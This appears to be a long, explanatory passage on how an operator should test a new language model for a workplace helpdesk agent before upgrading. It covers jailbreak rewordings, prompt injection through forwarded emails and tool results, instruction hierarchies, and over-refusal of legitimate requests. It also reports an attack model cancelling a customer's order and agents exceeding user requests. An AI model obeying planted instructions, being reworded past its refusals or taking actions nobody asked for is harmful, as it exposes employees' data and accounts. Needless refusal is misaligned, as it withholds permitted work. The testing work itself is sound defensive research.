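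The rule about tickets is the hardest to enforce outside the model. The agent has to read everybody's old tickets, because a colleague's ticket often contains the solution. The agent may pass on the solution, but not who had the problem or what else that person wrote, and a program can't easily tell the solution apart from those private details.

Following Rhodes and Singer, the company writes six cases of each type for this rule. In these cases, an employee asks what a colleague reported last week, or asks for help with a fault that a colleague also had. A manager asks about a ticket from her own team. Somebody claims that a director needs the information immediately. The manager's request may be permitted, in which case the policy needs another sentence.

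Each forbidden request should be paired with a similar permitted one, which goes into the must-complete set, just as each risky-looking legitimate task is paired with a forbidden one. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) does this for nine organisational policies. It has 25 requests per policy, some compliant and some not, and a further pair per policy to use while designing a solution.

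Some requests fall under two rules at once, such as a request to summarise a team's tickets when one of them contains a password. People should mark the replies to these requests. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which tests chatbots on combinations of an organisation's policies, reports that even strong annotators found replies to such requests hard to judge, and that estimated error rates depended on which family of models judged them. When Rhodes and Singer changed judges, the models' ranking stayed the same, but one model's score moved by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same judge therefore has to mark both models' replies here too.

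The set should first run with the guardrails off and with dummy tools, to show what the model does by itself. *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of models that propose responses to security incidents, uses this design and applies its policy checks only after the model has answered. It also runs each test with and without the rules in the prompt. The helpdesk company can do the same with its sentence about tickets. If the old model declines just as often without the sentence, its refusals come from the vendor's training, and the next model may not decline the same requests.

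### Why compliance was partly luck

Vendors train models to refuse requests that would be harmful whichever customer is using them, so no vendor has trained a model on the helpdesk's rule about tickets. When the old model kept that rule, it may have been following an instruction or applying some general caution about personal information, or it may not have been helpful enough to look the ticket up.

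Refusals are uneven even in the areas that vendors care about. Li and colleagues studied 16 models, which failed to deliver what the user asked for in 95 per cent of cases involving violent crime, but in only 47 per cent of cases involving specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions. Most operators' rules are closer to the second category.

Rhodes and Singer also tested models against their own vendors' published rules. GPT-4o broke 70.7 per cent of the tested hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec, while two Claude models broke 0 and 9.1 per cent of those in Anthropic's equivalent document. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the tests left out 88 rules that would have required asking for prohibited content, and Rhodes and Singer say that models follow such rules most reliably. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was also an Anthropic model. Even so, a model that breaks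 so many of its own vendor's rules is unlikely to follow an operator's rules dependably.

### What safe completion does to a test that expects "no"

With GPT-5, OpenAI changed how it trains its models to respond to potentially harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using two requests for the same technical information about igniting fireworks material. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request and flatly refused the one that sounded suspicious. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge the user's intent, so anyone who sounded innocent could get the same dangerous details.

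The change is mainly in the reward, the score that a model receives for each answer during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Under refusal training, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused. Under safe-completion training, one grader rates how well the answer keeps to OpenAI's content policy, *s*, and another rates how helpful it is, *h*. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

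*r* = *h* × *s*

In a made-up example, a full answer to a dangerous request might be perfectly helpful, but with *s* = 0 it scores 0. A flat refusal is safe but barely helpful, so with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1 it scores 0.1. An answer that explains the risks and gives the harmless part might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, and so score 0.6. A flat refusal is therefore one of the lowest-scoring safe answers, and the model learns to give the most helpful answer that stays within the policy.

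OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. Models were previously supposed to refuse anything that looked too much like a request for advice. The new policy forbids "meaningful facilitation", meaning help that would make a harmful act materially easier, and permits general information below that level. Models should still refuse a user who plainly states a harmful intention, even if the information requested is harmless.

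Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and used a reasoning model to grade the answers. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90 per cent of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85 per cent of o3's, and more often found GPT-5's more helpful. Because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, a cleaner comparison is between two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The new training improved safety on ambiguous prompts and made no overall difference on malicious ones, though safety declined slightly for malicious requests about wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures in that category were mostly minor. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, but the approach is no longer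 unusual, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

The difficulty for an operator is that *s* measures compliance with OpenAI's policy, not the operator's own rules. When an employee asks about a colleague's printer ticket, OpenAI's policy may allow an answer, and this kind of training then favours the more helpful one. The model receives the operator's rule only as an instruction. A reply that leaves out the colleague's name but repeats the rest of the ticket looks like a good safe completion, but it breaks the helpdesk's rule.

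A test that expects a flat "no" can fail a harmless reply and pass one that refuses at first but discloses the information later. Zang adds a risk specific to agents, where the model's helpful alternative may trigger a tool. For example, an agent might decline to reset a colleague's password, then offer to unlock the account instead and do it.

The company can avoid these mistakes by writing down, for each case, what the reply must not contain and which tool calls the agent must not make. Anything else is acceptable, including a refusal.

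In the helpdesk example, the first marking counted every reply without a clear refusal as a request granted. By that count, the old model granted 3 of the 120 forbidden requests and the new one 9. When people checked those replies against the written criteria and the tool log, they found that one of the old model's 3 and four of the new model's 9 had given nothing forbidden, so the correct counts are 2 and 5. In one of the replies they removed from the count, the new model wouldn't improve a phishing email but explained how staff could recognise it. The reviewers also have to read the replies that the first marking counted as refusals, since a reply can politely refuse and still disclose something forbidden. In this example, they found none that did.

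### Caution in one area, boldness in the next

Even a correct total can hide changes that cancel each other out. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, many users complained that its successors had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of its generation. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations about mental health and AI companionship, each with ten user messages. The researchers ran each conversation five times on each model, and an automated platform built on a language model scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

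| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total of six scores | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

Empathy and the total score hardly changed. But the newer models were better at noticing when someone was in danger and worse at withholding advice that should come from a professional. The upgrade would have been worse for an operator with a rule against medical advice, but better for one that mainly needed its agent to spot emergencies.

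The averages also didn't reflect low scores within conversations. In one conversation, a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, and GPT-4o's average for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, although it averaged 6.76 over the whole conversation. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In another, a user tried to manipulate the model into giving unsafe medical advice, and o4-mini scored between 3 and 4 for five replies in a row before recovering. A must-refuse case with several turns should therefore count as failed if any reply breaks the rule, even if the conversation ends well.

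Part of the difference may come from model size, since GPT-5-mini is a small model and GPT-4o was a flagship. The scores came from a single automated platform, and with five runs of each conversation, the results for single scenarios are rough. Even with these limits, the total is a poor guide to the separate scores, so the helpdesk company should report its results rule by rule.

### Small changes of wording

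A model that refuses a request once may grant it when it is reworded. Heverin (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, using direct requests for harmful material, not prompt injections. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused all of the original requests. Heverin reworded each one 25 times and marked the 3,274 replies by hand as refused, partly granted or fully granted.

Both models refused about 95 per cent of the rewordings, but 27.7 per cent of the original prompts succeeded at least once in 25 attempts on GPT-4o, and 31.8 per cent did on GPT-4.1. The subject of a request mattered more than its phrasing. Requests for ransomware notes, the messages that demand money after an attack, succeeded in 16 per cent of attempts on GPT-4o and 24 per cent on GPT-4.1, while requests for working malware never succeeded. This suggests that the helpdesk's rule on phishing emails most needs testing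 with rewordings, because phishing emails are also persuasive text.

The study is small and exploratory, and it may overstate the effect of wording. Some rewordings asked for a more general answer, which may have been harmless. Heverin also describes no control in which he sent the unchanged prompt 25 times. Models sometimes answer the same prompt differently, so a few of the successes may have been due to chance.

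Models can also be inconsistent in refusing legitimate requests. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) reworded 2,000 harmless prompts that superficially resemble risky ones five times each, producing about 10,000 prompts. They compared each refused prompt with the most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. Mistral 7B refused under 5 per cent of the prompts and Llama 2 13B refused 62 per cent, but similar shares of their refusals, 41 and 50 per cent, seriously conflicted with a prompt the model had accepted. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that the remaining refusals are consistent. The researchers identified refusals by stock phrases and allowed fairly loose rewordings, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

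The company can word each of the most important cases in both sets about five ways and report how many of these clusters contain at least one failure. It should include the languages its employees use, because Zang notes that safety training tends to be weaker in languages with less training text.

### Production length, with tools

Most safety tests use short prompts, but a helpdesk agent may have a long email thread and a dozen old tickets in front of it when a forbidden request arrives. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether length matters. It used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that an agent carries out with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of filler (roughly 150,000 English words).

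GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 per cent. The paper's abstract gives Grok 4 Fast's rate as about 10 per cent by 200,000 tokens, but the main text reports that it had halved, which would be about 40. GPT-5 refused nearly everything at every length tested.

A lower refusal rate on long prompts doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Grok 4 Fast's performance on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it could no longer do much of anything. GPT-4.1-nano's rising refusals may not reflect caution either, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered them. They used mostly random text as filler, tested only four models and reached three of them through OpenRouter, which may add its own filters. The size of these effects probably won't carry over to a real helpdesk, but the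 results show that a refusal rate measured on short prompts may not hold on long ones.

They also found that a small share of refusals came after the agent had begun the task. These refusals look like passes in the final message, but the agent may already have searched for the information or called a tool, and only the tool log shows this.

Length seems to matter most when the harmful purpose isn't stated. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that most models still refused explicit harmful requests in long contexts. Refusals dropped sharply when the model had to work out the purpose from scattered information, and often fell further as the context grew. More reasoning effort helped models refuse. Operators should therefore run the must-refuse set at the effort setting the live agent will use, and rerun it if they lower that setting to save money.

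To run the set at production length, the company should replay each helpdesk case inside a full conversation from the logs, with the usual tickets and tool results and a dummy version of every tool. It should place the forbidden request early in some runs and late in others, because the position of the filler also affected performance in the experiments.

### Replacing old attack prompts

Plain requests, such as an employee asking for a colleague's ticket, stay useful as tests for as long as the rule exists, but adversarial prompts, written to get round a model's training, lose their value. Vendors train against published attacks, and attackers move on to methods that the old prompts don't contain. An attack found by trial and error on the old model is also fitted to that model's weaknesses, and Mitra's replayed attacks on Gemma show how little testers can learn about another generation from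 such prompts.

A falling success rate on old prompts can therefore mean that the model has become safer, or only that the prompts are out of date. The company can keep them as a quick check for sudden regressions, but it should date each one and report the old and new prompts separately. At every upgrade, it also needs new attempts against the new model in its own harness. These can come from red teamers, an automated tool that the vendor's terms allow, and incidents in the logs. Some should span several turns. According to Zang, one multi-turn method outperformed single-turn attacks on GPT-4 by 29 to 61 per cent.

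The fresh attempts measure something different from the fixed set. If red teamers find failures in a week on the new model but found none in an afternoon on the old one, they have not shown that the new model is worse. To compare the models, the company should give the same people the same amount of time on each.

### Four disclosures and thirty clean results

The new model committed five breaches. It disclosed another employee's ticket four times and polished one phishing email after the user called it a mock-up. The old model had one breach of each kind. In three of the new model's four disclosures, the employee hadn't asked about a colleague. The agent found a similar fault in an old ticket, passed on the solution, and added whose computer it was and what that person had said about it. These three happened only in the full agent, after the search tool had returned several tickets, so a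 short test without tools would have missed them.

Four failures in 24 cases is 17 per cent, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 37 per cent. The rise from one failure to four could easily be chance. If the old model's one failure is among the new model's four, the models differ on three cases, all of which the new model fails. Equally good models would split three cases this unevenly one time in four. But for a forbidden action, the company doesn't need to prove that the new model is worse than the old one. It has four examples of the agent breaking a rule that nothing else enforces. The next step is to state the rule more precisely in the standing instructions, compare the results with and without the new sentence, and test again on held-back disclosure cases.

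The password cases look much better, since neither model tried to reset somebody else's password in any of the 30. But a model could pass all 30 and still have a substantial failure rate. If it wrongly grants a share *p* of such requests, the chance that it passes *n* different cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that wrongly grants 9.5 per cent of them would therefore still pass all 30 cases about 5 per cent of the time.

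The rule of three gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. After *n* cases with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, at 95 per cent confidence. That is 10 per cent for 30 cases and 1 per cent for 300. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It applies only when there were no failures, and it assumes that the cases are a fair sample of the requests people will make. Invented cases seldom are, so the real uncertainty is greater.

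Running the same 30 cases ten times each doesn't bring the limit down to 1 per cent, because the 300 results still cover only 30 requests and failures tend to concentrate in particular requests. In Heverin's data, GPT-4o's 71 failures came from only 18 of the 65 original prompts, whereas about 44 prompts would have had at least one if the failures had been spread at random. The clinical comparison has the same problem. Its statistics treat 70 conversations per model as separate observations, although they are 14 scenarios run five times each, so the evidence for its differences is weaker than the published probabilities suggest.

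Repeated runs still help catch requests that succeed only occasionally, as they do intermittent refusals. Zang thinks an attacker can exploit any failure seen even once in testing by trying repeatedly. The company should therefore run every case the same number of times on both models and count a case as failed if any run fails.

Testing alone would need about 300 different cases without a failure to lower the upper limit on the password rule's failure rate to 1 per cent. Correcting the password tool would be much less work.

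## Testing whose instructions the new model follows

The company's conflict set has 50 hostile cases, in which the agent should ignore an instruction, and 30 legitimate ones, in which it should follow one. The company needs both because a model that ignored everything it read in a document would pass all the hostile cases, and one that obeyed everything would pass most of the legitimate ones.

### How models learn to rank instructions

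A language model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of a forwarded email as one stream of text. Markers show where each part begins, but the model learns to give the parts different weight only through training.

The idea of training this ranking goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which argued that models often gave an application's own instructions no more weight than text from strangers. It proposed ranking the system message, written by the application's developer, above the user's message, and the user's message above tool results. A model should follow a lower instruction only if it fits the higher ones. For example, a company's car-sales bot should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but ignore a customer who tells it to become a gardening helper.

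Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made their training examples in two ways. For instructions that agreed with higher-level ones, they split a request with several parts across different levels and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top. For instructions that conflicted with higher-level ones, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level ones. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks better on every main test, by up to 63 per cent, and also resisted types of attack left out of the training.

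"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training a model never to follow instructions in web pages or tool results, on the assumption that all such instructions are illegitimate. It lists this simplification as something to refine later. A helpdesk agent trained this way would be hard to hijack through an email, but it might also refuse to follow the steps in an old ticket.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a more flexible rule. In the October 2025 edition, tool results and quoted text still have no authority by default, but a higher instruction can delegate authority to them, as the employee does when she asks the agent to follow the ticket. This authority has limits. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow an internal wiki page that an attacker has altered, and the assistant should stop and ask before it switches off two-factor authentication. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*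 (2026) describe an August 2026 revision of the Spec, but none of the changes listed concerns the ranking.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as a procedure. It starts with *B*₀, the set of all possible replies, and goes through the sources in order of authority: system, developer, user, tool. Each source *i* allows some set of replies, *C*ᵢ. Then:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if at least one reply remains; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

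Each instruction narrows the replies the model can give, and the model skips any instruction that would leave it with no permitted reply. Suppose the helpdesk company forbids naming a ticket's owner, and an employee asks for a short answer in Spanish. The agent can follow both instructions, so it gives a short Spanish answer without the name. If she then asks for the name, no reply can satisfy both her and the company, so the agent ignores that request.

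Taken literally, this procedure has a gap, because it has the agent follow an instruction in a tool result whenever no higher-ranking instruction forbids it. For example, an instruction in a phishing email to include a link in the reply may not break any company rule. Under the Model Spec, the agent should still ignore it, because nobody gave the email any authority. The company's hostile test cases should therefore include some planted instructions that don't conflict with any other instruction.

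### What the 2026 training gained and what it cost

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on simple tasks. In each task, a high-ranking source sets a rule that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model writes a lower-ranking message designed to make the trained model break the rule, tries it out and revises it. Simple rules make the results easier to interpret, because a failure on a complicated rule may only mean that the model couldn't follow it.

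OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) compares GPT-5-Mini with a retrained version. On average over 16 tests, the share of instruction conflicts the model resolved correctly rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent after retraining. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack both versions, with a bounty for success, and let them refine their attacks. The attackers succeeded in 36.2 per cent of their tasks against the original and 11.7 per cent against the retrained version. The paper describes the retrained version as an internal model, so an operator shouldn't assume that the GPT-5-Mini on sale performs as well.

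For an operator, the most useful experiment is one in which the researchers left out part of the training. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model failed if it refused. For example, the instructions might contain a password and state that it isn't confidential. The researchers trained one version with these tasks and one without:

| Training | Resolved real conflicts correctly | Score on harmless requests that look like conflicts | Helpfulness score on safety tests |
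|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without the harmless look-alikes | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

The version without these tasks was slightly harder to attack but much worse at following legitimate instructions. A vendor that published only the attack results could present that version as an improvement.

Even with the full training, the model's win rate against OpenAI's older model o1 on realistic chat questions fell from 71 to 66 per cent, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues call these regressions slight, which is fair next to the security gain, but users might notice them.

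Training on diverse simulated conflicts also seems to help, as *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports. Its method trains the model to treat a high-priority instruction like a function in a program and a low-priority one like the data the function works on. A test set also benefits from variety, because fifty versions of one planted sentence would mostly show how the model handles that sentence.

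### The same words under a different label

A model's input identifies the source of each piece of text only by the label, or role, that the harness gives it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes how training leads models to give more weight to anything under a privileged label. A harness that mistakenly puts a stranger's words under a privileged label therefore gives the stranger authority.

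Each vendor defines its own labels and trains its models on them, so the same label can mean different things. In the 2024 scheme, the operator wrote the system message, and operators still write the system prompt for Anthropic's models. In OpenAI's current scheme, only OpenAI writes system messages, and operators put their rules in the developer message, which ranks one level lower. OpenAI may add system messages that the operator can't see.

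The "user" label needs the most care. OpenAI defines it as input from end users, or a catch-all for data someone wants to give the model. If the helpdesk's harness pastes a forwarded email into the user message without marking it as quoted or untrusted, the email's instructions look like the employee's own.

A model can protect the same rule better in one type of message than in another. Guo and colleagues ran attacks from TensorTrust, an online game about getting past a model's instructions, with the rule to be protected in the system message and again in the developer message. GPT-5-Mini scored 86 per cent with the rule in the system message and 76 per cent with it in the developer message. The retrained version scored 94 and 91 per cent, respectively. An operator who changes vendors and finds that planted instructions suddenly work should check where the harness puts each piece of text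 before blaming the model.

Operators should also be careful about adding their own levels to the instruction hierarchy. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), earlier published training recipes stopped at three or four levels. If the helpdesk company wants a manager's instructions to outrank an employee's, it should enforce that in code, because the model has probably never learned that ranking.

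### Why a more literal model can be easier to hijack

A planted instruction works only if the model accepts it as one it should follow and then carries it out correctly. Operators want models that carry out instructions precisely, so vendors train for that. Unless the training also improves the model's judgement about where an instruction came from, the model will carry out planted instructions more precisely too. Guo and colleagues observe that instruction-following training can push models towards complying with malicious requests.

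The effect isn't inevitable, because a more literal model should also follow the operator's rules more strictly, including a rule that forwarded emails are evidence and never a source of instructions. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the prompt, so the operator has to measure it.

An agent can become much less resistant to injected instructions when its model is upgraded. Zang describes a customer whose agent's resistance fell from 94 to 71 per cent when it moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, so its failures rose almost fivefold. The failures came from instructions hidden in retrieved documents. Zang's employer, Promptfoo, ran the tests on its own harness. Zang gives no date or number of tests, and he doesn't explain how the harness scored resistance.

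Whether chance could explain the gap between the models depends heavily on the number of tests. If both models took the same tests, the percentages could come from as few as 17, with the old model passing 16 and the new one 12. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in six. With 100 tests, the same percentage gap would occur by chance less than one time in 10,000. A company that sells this kind of testing probably ran far more than 17 tests, but readers can't confirm that.

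More precise execution is also unlikely to explain the whole drop. If both models accepted the same share of planted instructions and GPT-4.1 was only better at carrying them out, that share would have to be at least 29 per cent, and GPT-4o would have had to fail to carry out about four in five of the instructions it accepted. More likely, GPT-4.1 also accepted more of them. The customer's prompt may have contributed, since it was presumably written for GPT-4o. One of the fixes was to update the system prompt for the new model, which also suggests that the old prompt contributed. The other two were a classifier on the agent's output and stricter control of its tool calls.

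Zang doesn't report the score after the fixes or how much each fix contributed. He also doesn't say whether GPT-4.1 had become better at following legitimate instructions in documents, as one would expect of a more literal model. His published example test puts the operator's instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's question into a single prompt. If the customer's agent did the same, no labels marked where an instruction came from, and the model could use only the instruction's wording to decide whether to follow it.

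### Later gains, and the attacks that still work

GPT-4.1 was weak here, but OpenAI's later models did not get steadily worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for how well several generations of its reasoning models resisted instructions planted in tool results. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

| Attacks resisted | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
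|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Through search and function calling (stronger attacks) | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% | 94.6% | 89.7% |

The newer models now score too similarly on the easier test for it to tell them apart. On the harder test, roughly one attack in ten still works against Sol and Luna. OpenAI gives no score on the harder test for GPT-5.5, the version just before GPT-5.6, so the table doesn't show whether upgrading from GPT-5.5 will make an agent more or less resistant to attacks.

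OpenAI attributes much of the recent progress to GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. It rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defending models for resisting while still finishing their tasks, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a direct injection, the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for these attacks, Sol has one-sixth as many failures as the company's best production model from four months earlier, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which doesn't name the earlier model.

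Indirect injection is the greater risk for a helpdesk, because its employees are mostly honest but many of the emails they forward are deceptive. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the figures that OpenAI added to the system card in August. GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time, and its indirect attacks 3.77 per cent of the time, about 75 times as often. The indirect attacks succeeded 3.32 per cent of the time against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna.

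A rate of 3.77 per cent is low for one attempt, but an attacker can send more than one email. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would succeed at least once 54 per cent of the time. TechRepublic points out that these rates describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real break-in. GPT-Red can also watch how its target responds and adjust, which a stranger emailing a helpdesk usually can't. But practising on a copy of the target may be enough. GPT-Red rehearsed on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order.

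A different attacker may do better than GPT-Red did, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to test it. Of the three versions, Luna scored worst on search and function calling but best against GPT-Red, so an operator choosing between them would need its own results. OpenAI writes that it checked for over-refusal and that the gains didn't come from refusing legitimate requests, but it doesn't publish the figures, which would be the most useful ones for judging how the model handles an operator's legitimate conflict cases.

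OpenAI's scores in the table above rise with each generation, while Anthropic's models became somewhat less resistant in several agent settings between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, before safeguards were applied. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that strong injections succeed against GPT-5.6 about as often as against Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.5 is an older model, and each vendor writes its own attacks. None of these figures shows which vendor's model would protect the helpdesk better.

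### Who wrote it and where it arrives

The helpdesk company sorts its conflict cases by who wrote the instruction and where the agent finds it. The same sentence can be legitimate for one combination of author and location and hostile for another.

| Who wrote the instruction | In the standing instructions | In the employee's message | In a tool result, such as a forwarded email or an old ticket |
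|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Legitimate, 6 cases: log every phishing report, although the employee asks the agent not to bother | None, because the agent can't verify a pasted notice | Legitimate, 8 cases: the official repair guide, which the standing instructions tell the agent to follow |
| The employee using the agent | None | Legitimate, 6 cases: a harmless request that sounds like an override, such as "forget the explanation, just give me the verdict". Hostile, 10 cases: a forged notice that the IT department has suspended a rule | None |
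| Somebody else | None, and if the harness puts outside text here, the company should fix the harness | Hostile, 12 cases: an email with a planted line, pasted in by an employee who hasn't noticed it | Legitimate, 10 cases: repair steps in an old ticket that the employee asks the agent to follow. Hostile, 28 cases: a planted line in a forwarded email or ticket |

The company's hostile test cases don't include employees who openly ask to skip the identity check, because the identity service blocks those resets whatever the model does.

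Each hostile case needs a control run with the planted line removed. If the agent calls the email safe in both runs, the planted line didn't cause the mistake. Wallace and colleagues trained models to answer as though they had never seen a planted instruction, which suggests that the two replies should match. For a helpdesk, though, the verdict with the planted line should be at least as suspicious as the verdict without it, because the line itself is a sign of phishing.

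Testers also have to decide how to respond when the agent asks for confirmation. In a legitimate case they can send a scripted "yes, go ahead", as they do for needless clarifying questions. In a hostile case the same reply would give the planted instruction the employee's authority, and the test would no longer show whether the agent resists it. Testers should therefore stop the test when the agent asks, and count the question as resistance. The Model Spec recommends asking when a user pastes in an article that ends with a suspicious request.

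The company runs all of this in the full harness, because a shortened test that pastes emails into the user message would test the wrong case. It also compares the tool log with what each employee asked for, because a model that resists planted instructions can still take actions that nobody requested. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that in programming tasks the new models went beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

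### When the agent treats its own company as an attacker

The opposite failure, ignoring a legitimate instruction, is harder to notice because the agent usually gives some other answer instead of refusing. For example, an agent told to follow the official repair guide might instead give an employee general advice about restarting the computer, and the employee may never learn that the guide existed. Testers can catch this by checking whether the reply contains the guide's steps.

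Training a model to resist attacks can make it worse at following harmless instructions. In the 2024 experiments by Wallace and colleagues, the model with this training followed harmless instructions nearly as well as the model without it on most tests, but did worse on two. One test used innocent questions about the system message, and the other used harmless requests that looked like attacks. The researchers had made both tests difficult on purpose and expected little effect in normal use. But a helpdesk handles suspicious text all day, so its normal use is closer to those two tests than most normal use is.

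An upgrade is especially likely to cause problems for operators who send the agent their own instructions through a tool. For example, an operator may store a repair guide in a database for the agent to look up. An older model may have followed the guide, but a newer model that gives tool results no authority may read it and disregard it. The operator can prevent this by stating in the standing instructions which source the agent should follow and for what purpose. This permission should be narrow, because anyone who can edit the guide can then instruct the agent.

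### One score for two changes

The company runs the 80 cases on both models and counts the errors. An error is following the planted instruction in a hostile case or ignoring the genuine instruction in a legitimate one.

| Cases | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Planted line in a tool result (28) | 2 | 5 |
| Planted line in pasted text (12) | 1 | 3 |
| Forged notice from an employee (10) | 1 | 1 |
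| **All hostile cases (50)** | **4** | **9** |
| Repair steps in an old ticket (10) | 3 | 1 |
| Official repair guide (8) | 2 | 0 |
| Company rule against an employee's wish (6) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless request that sounds like an override (6) | 0 | 0 |
| **All legitimate cases (30)** | **5** | **1** |

The new model is more likely than the old one to act on instructions it finds in documents, whether they are legitimate or planted. It follows planted instructions in 18 per cent of cases, against 8 per cent for the old model, and ignores legitimate ones in 3 per cent, against 17 per cent. A single instruction-following score would show almost no change, because the old model handles 71 of the 80 cases correctly and the new one 70.

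Which model scores higher can depend on how the company calculates the score. Counting all 80 cases equally puts the old model slightly ahead. Averaging the success rates of the two groups puts the new model ahead, with 89.3 per cent to the old model's 87.7. The results differ because the first method gives the hostile cases, the larger group, more weight.

Neither change is certain. If the new model failed every hostile case that the old one failed, they differ on five cases, and two equally good models would differ in the same direction on all five one time in 16. The same calculation for the legitimate cases gives one time in eight. The new model's true rate of following planted instructions could be anywhere from about 9 to 31 per cent, and the company would need to test more cases to narrow that range.

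The trade-off is also different in real traffic, where planted instructions are rare. If one clash in 100 is hostile, then in 10,000 clashes the new model would follow 10 more planted instructions than the old one and ignore 1,320 fewer genuine ones. The new model is worse only if following a planted instruction does more than about 130 times as much harm as ignoring a genuine one. That is quite possible at a helpdesk, where an employee loses some time if the agent ignores a repair guide but can lose her login details if it calls a phishing email safe. The share of hostile emails would probably also rise once attackers learned that their instructions worked.

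The company therefore reads all nine failures rather than relying on the rate alone. In two of them, the agent also tried to call the password tool. The identity service blocked both calls because nobody in those test sessions had proved who they were. If an employee had already passed that check, a line in an email could have led the agent to reset a colleague's password, because the tool doesn't check whose account it resets.

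The most reliable remedy is to withhold the password tool while the agent is examining a forwarded email, because it never needs the tool for that task. The company can also rewrite the standing instructions to say that forwarded emails are only evidence, and that the agent may follow the official guide and any ticket the employee points to. It should then rerun all 80 cases, holding some back until the wording is final. A blunter instruction to ignore everything in documents could easily reduce the nine errors but raise the other count, now one, again.

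Defences that the company added for the old model also need retesting, with the new model run both with and without them. Guo and colleagues tried several common ones, such as repeating the operator's rules after the untrusted text or having a second model rewrite the reply. On GPT-5-Mini, some of these raised resistance with a small loss of ability. On the retrained version, the gains were smaller and the losses larger, and some defences made the model both less resistant and less capable. A monitor that checked each reply for broken rules still helped against people who kept adapting their attacks, cutting their success rate from 11.7 to 7.1 per cent.

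## Sending refused requests to another model

The vendor's classifier stopped eight of the helpdesk's 40 phishing tasks on the new model, and the old model completed all eight. Until the company gets verified access, if it ever does, it can send those tasks to the old model. Anthropic's API has this fallback built in, so the harness doesn't have to make the second request itself.

A vendor may have reason to block a request on one model and then answer it on another, because the same answer may carry less risk when it comes from a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also set Fable 5's classifiers to stop many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. People whose harmless requests are blocked still get an answer, though from a less capable model.

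### How one request reaches two models

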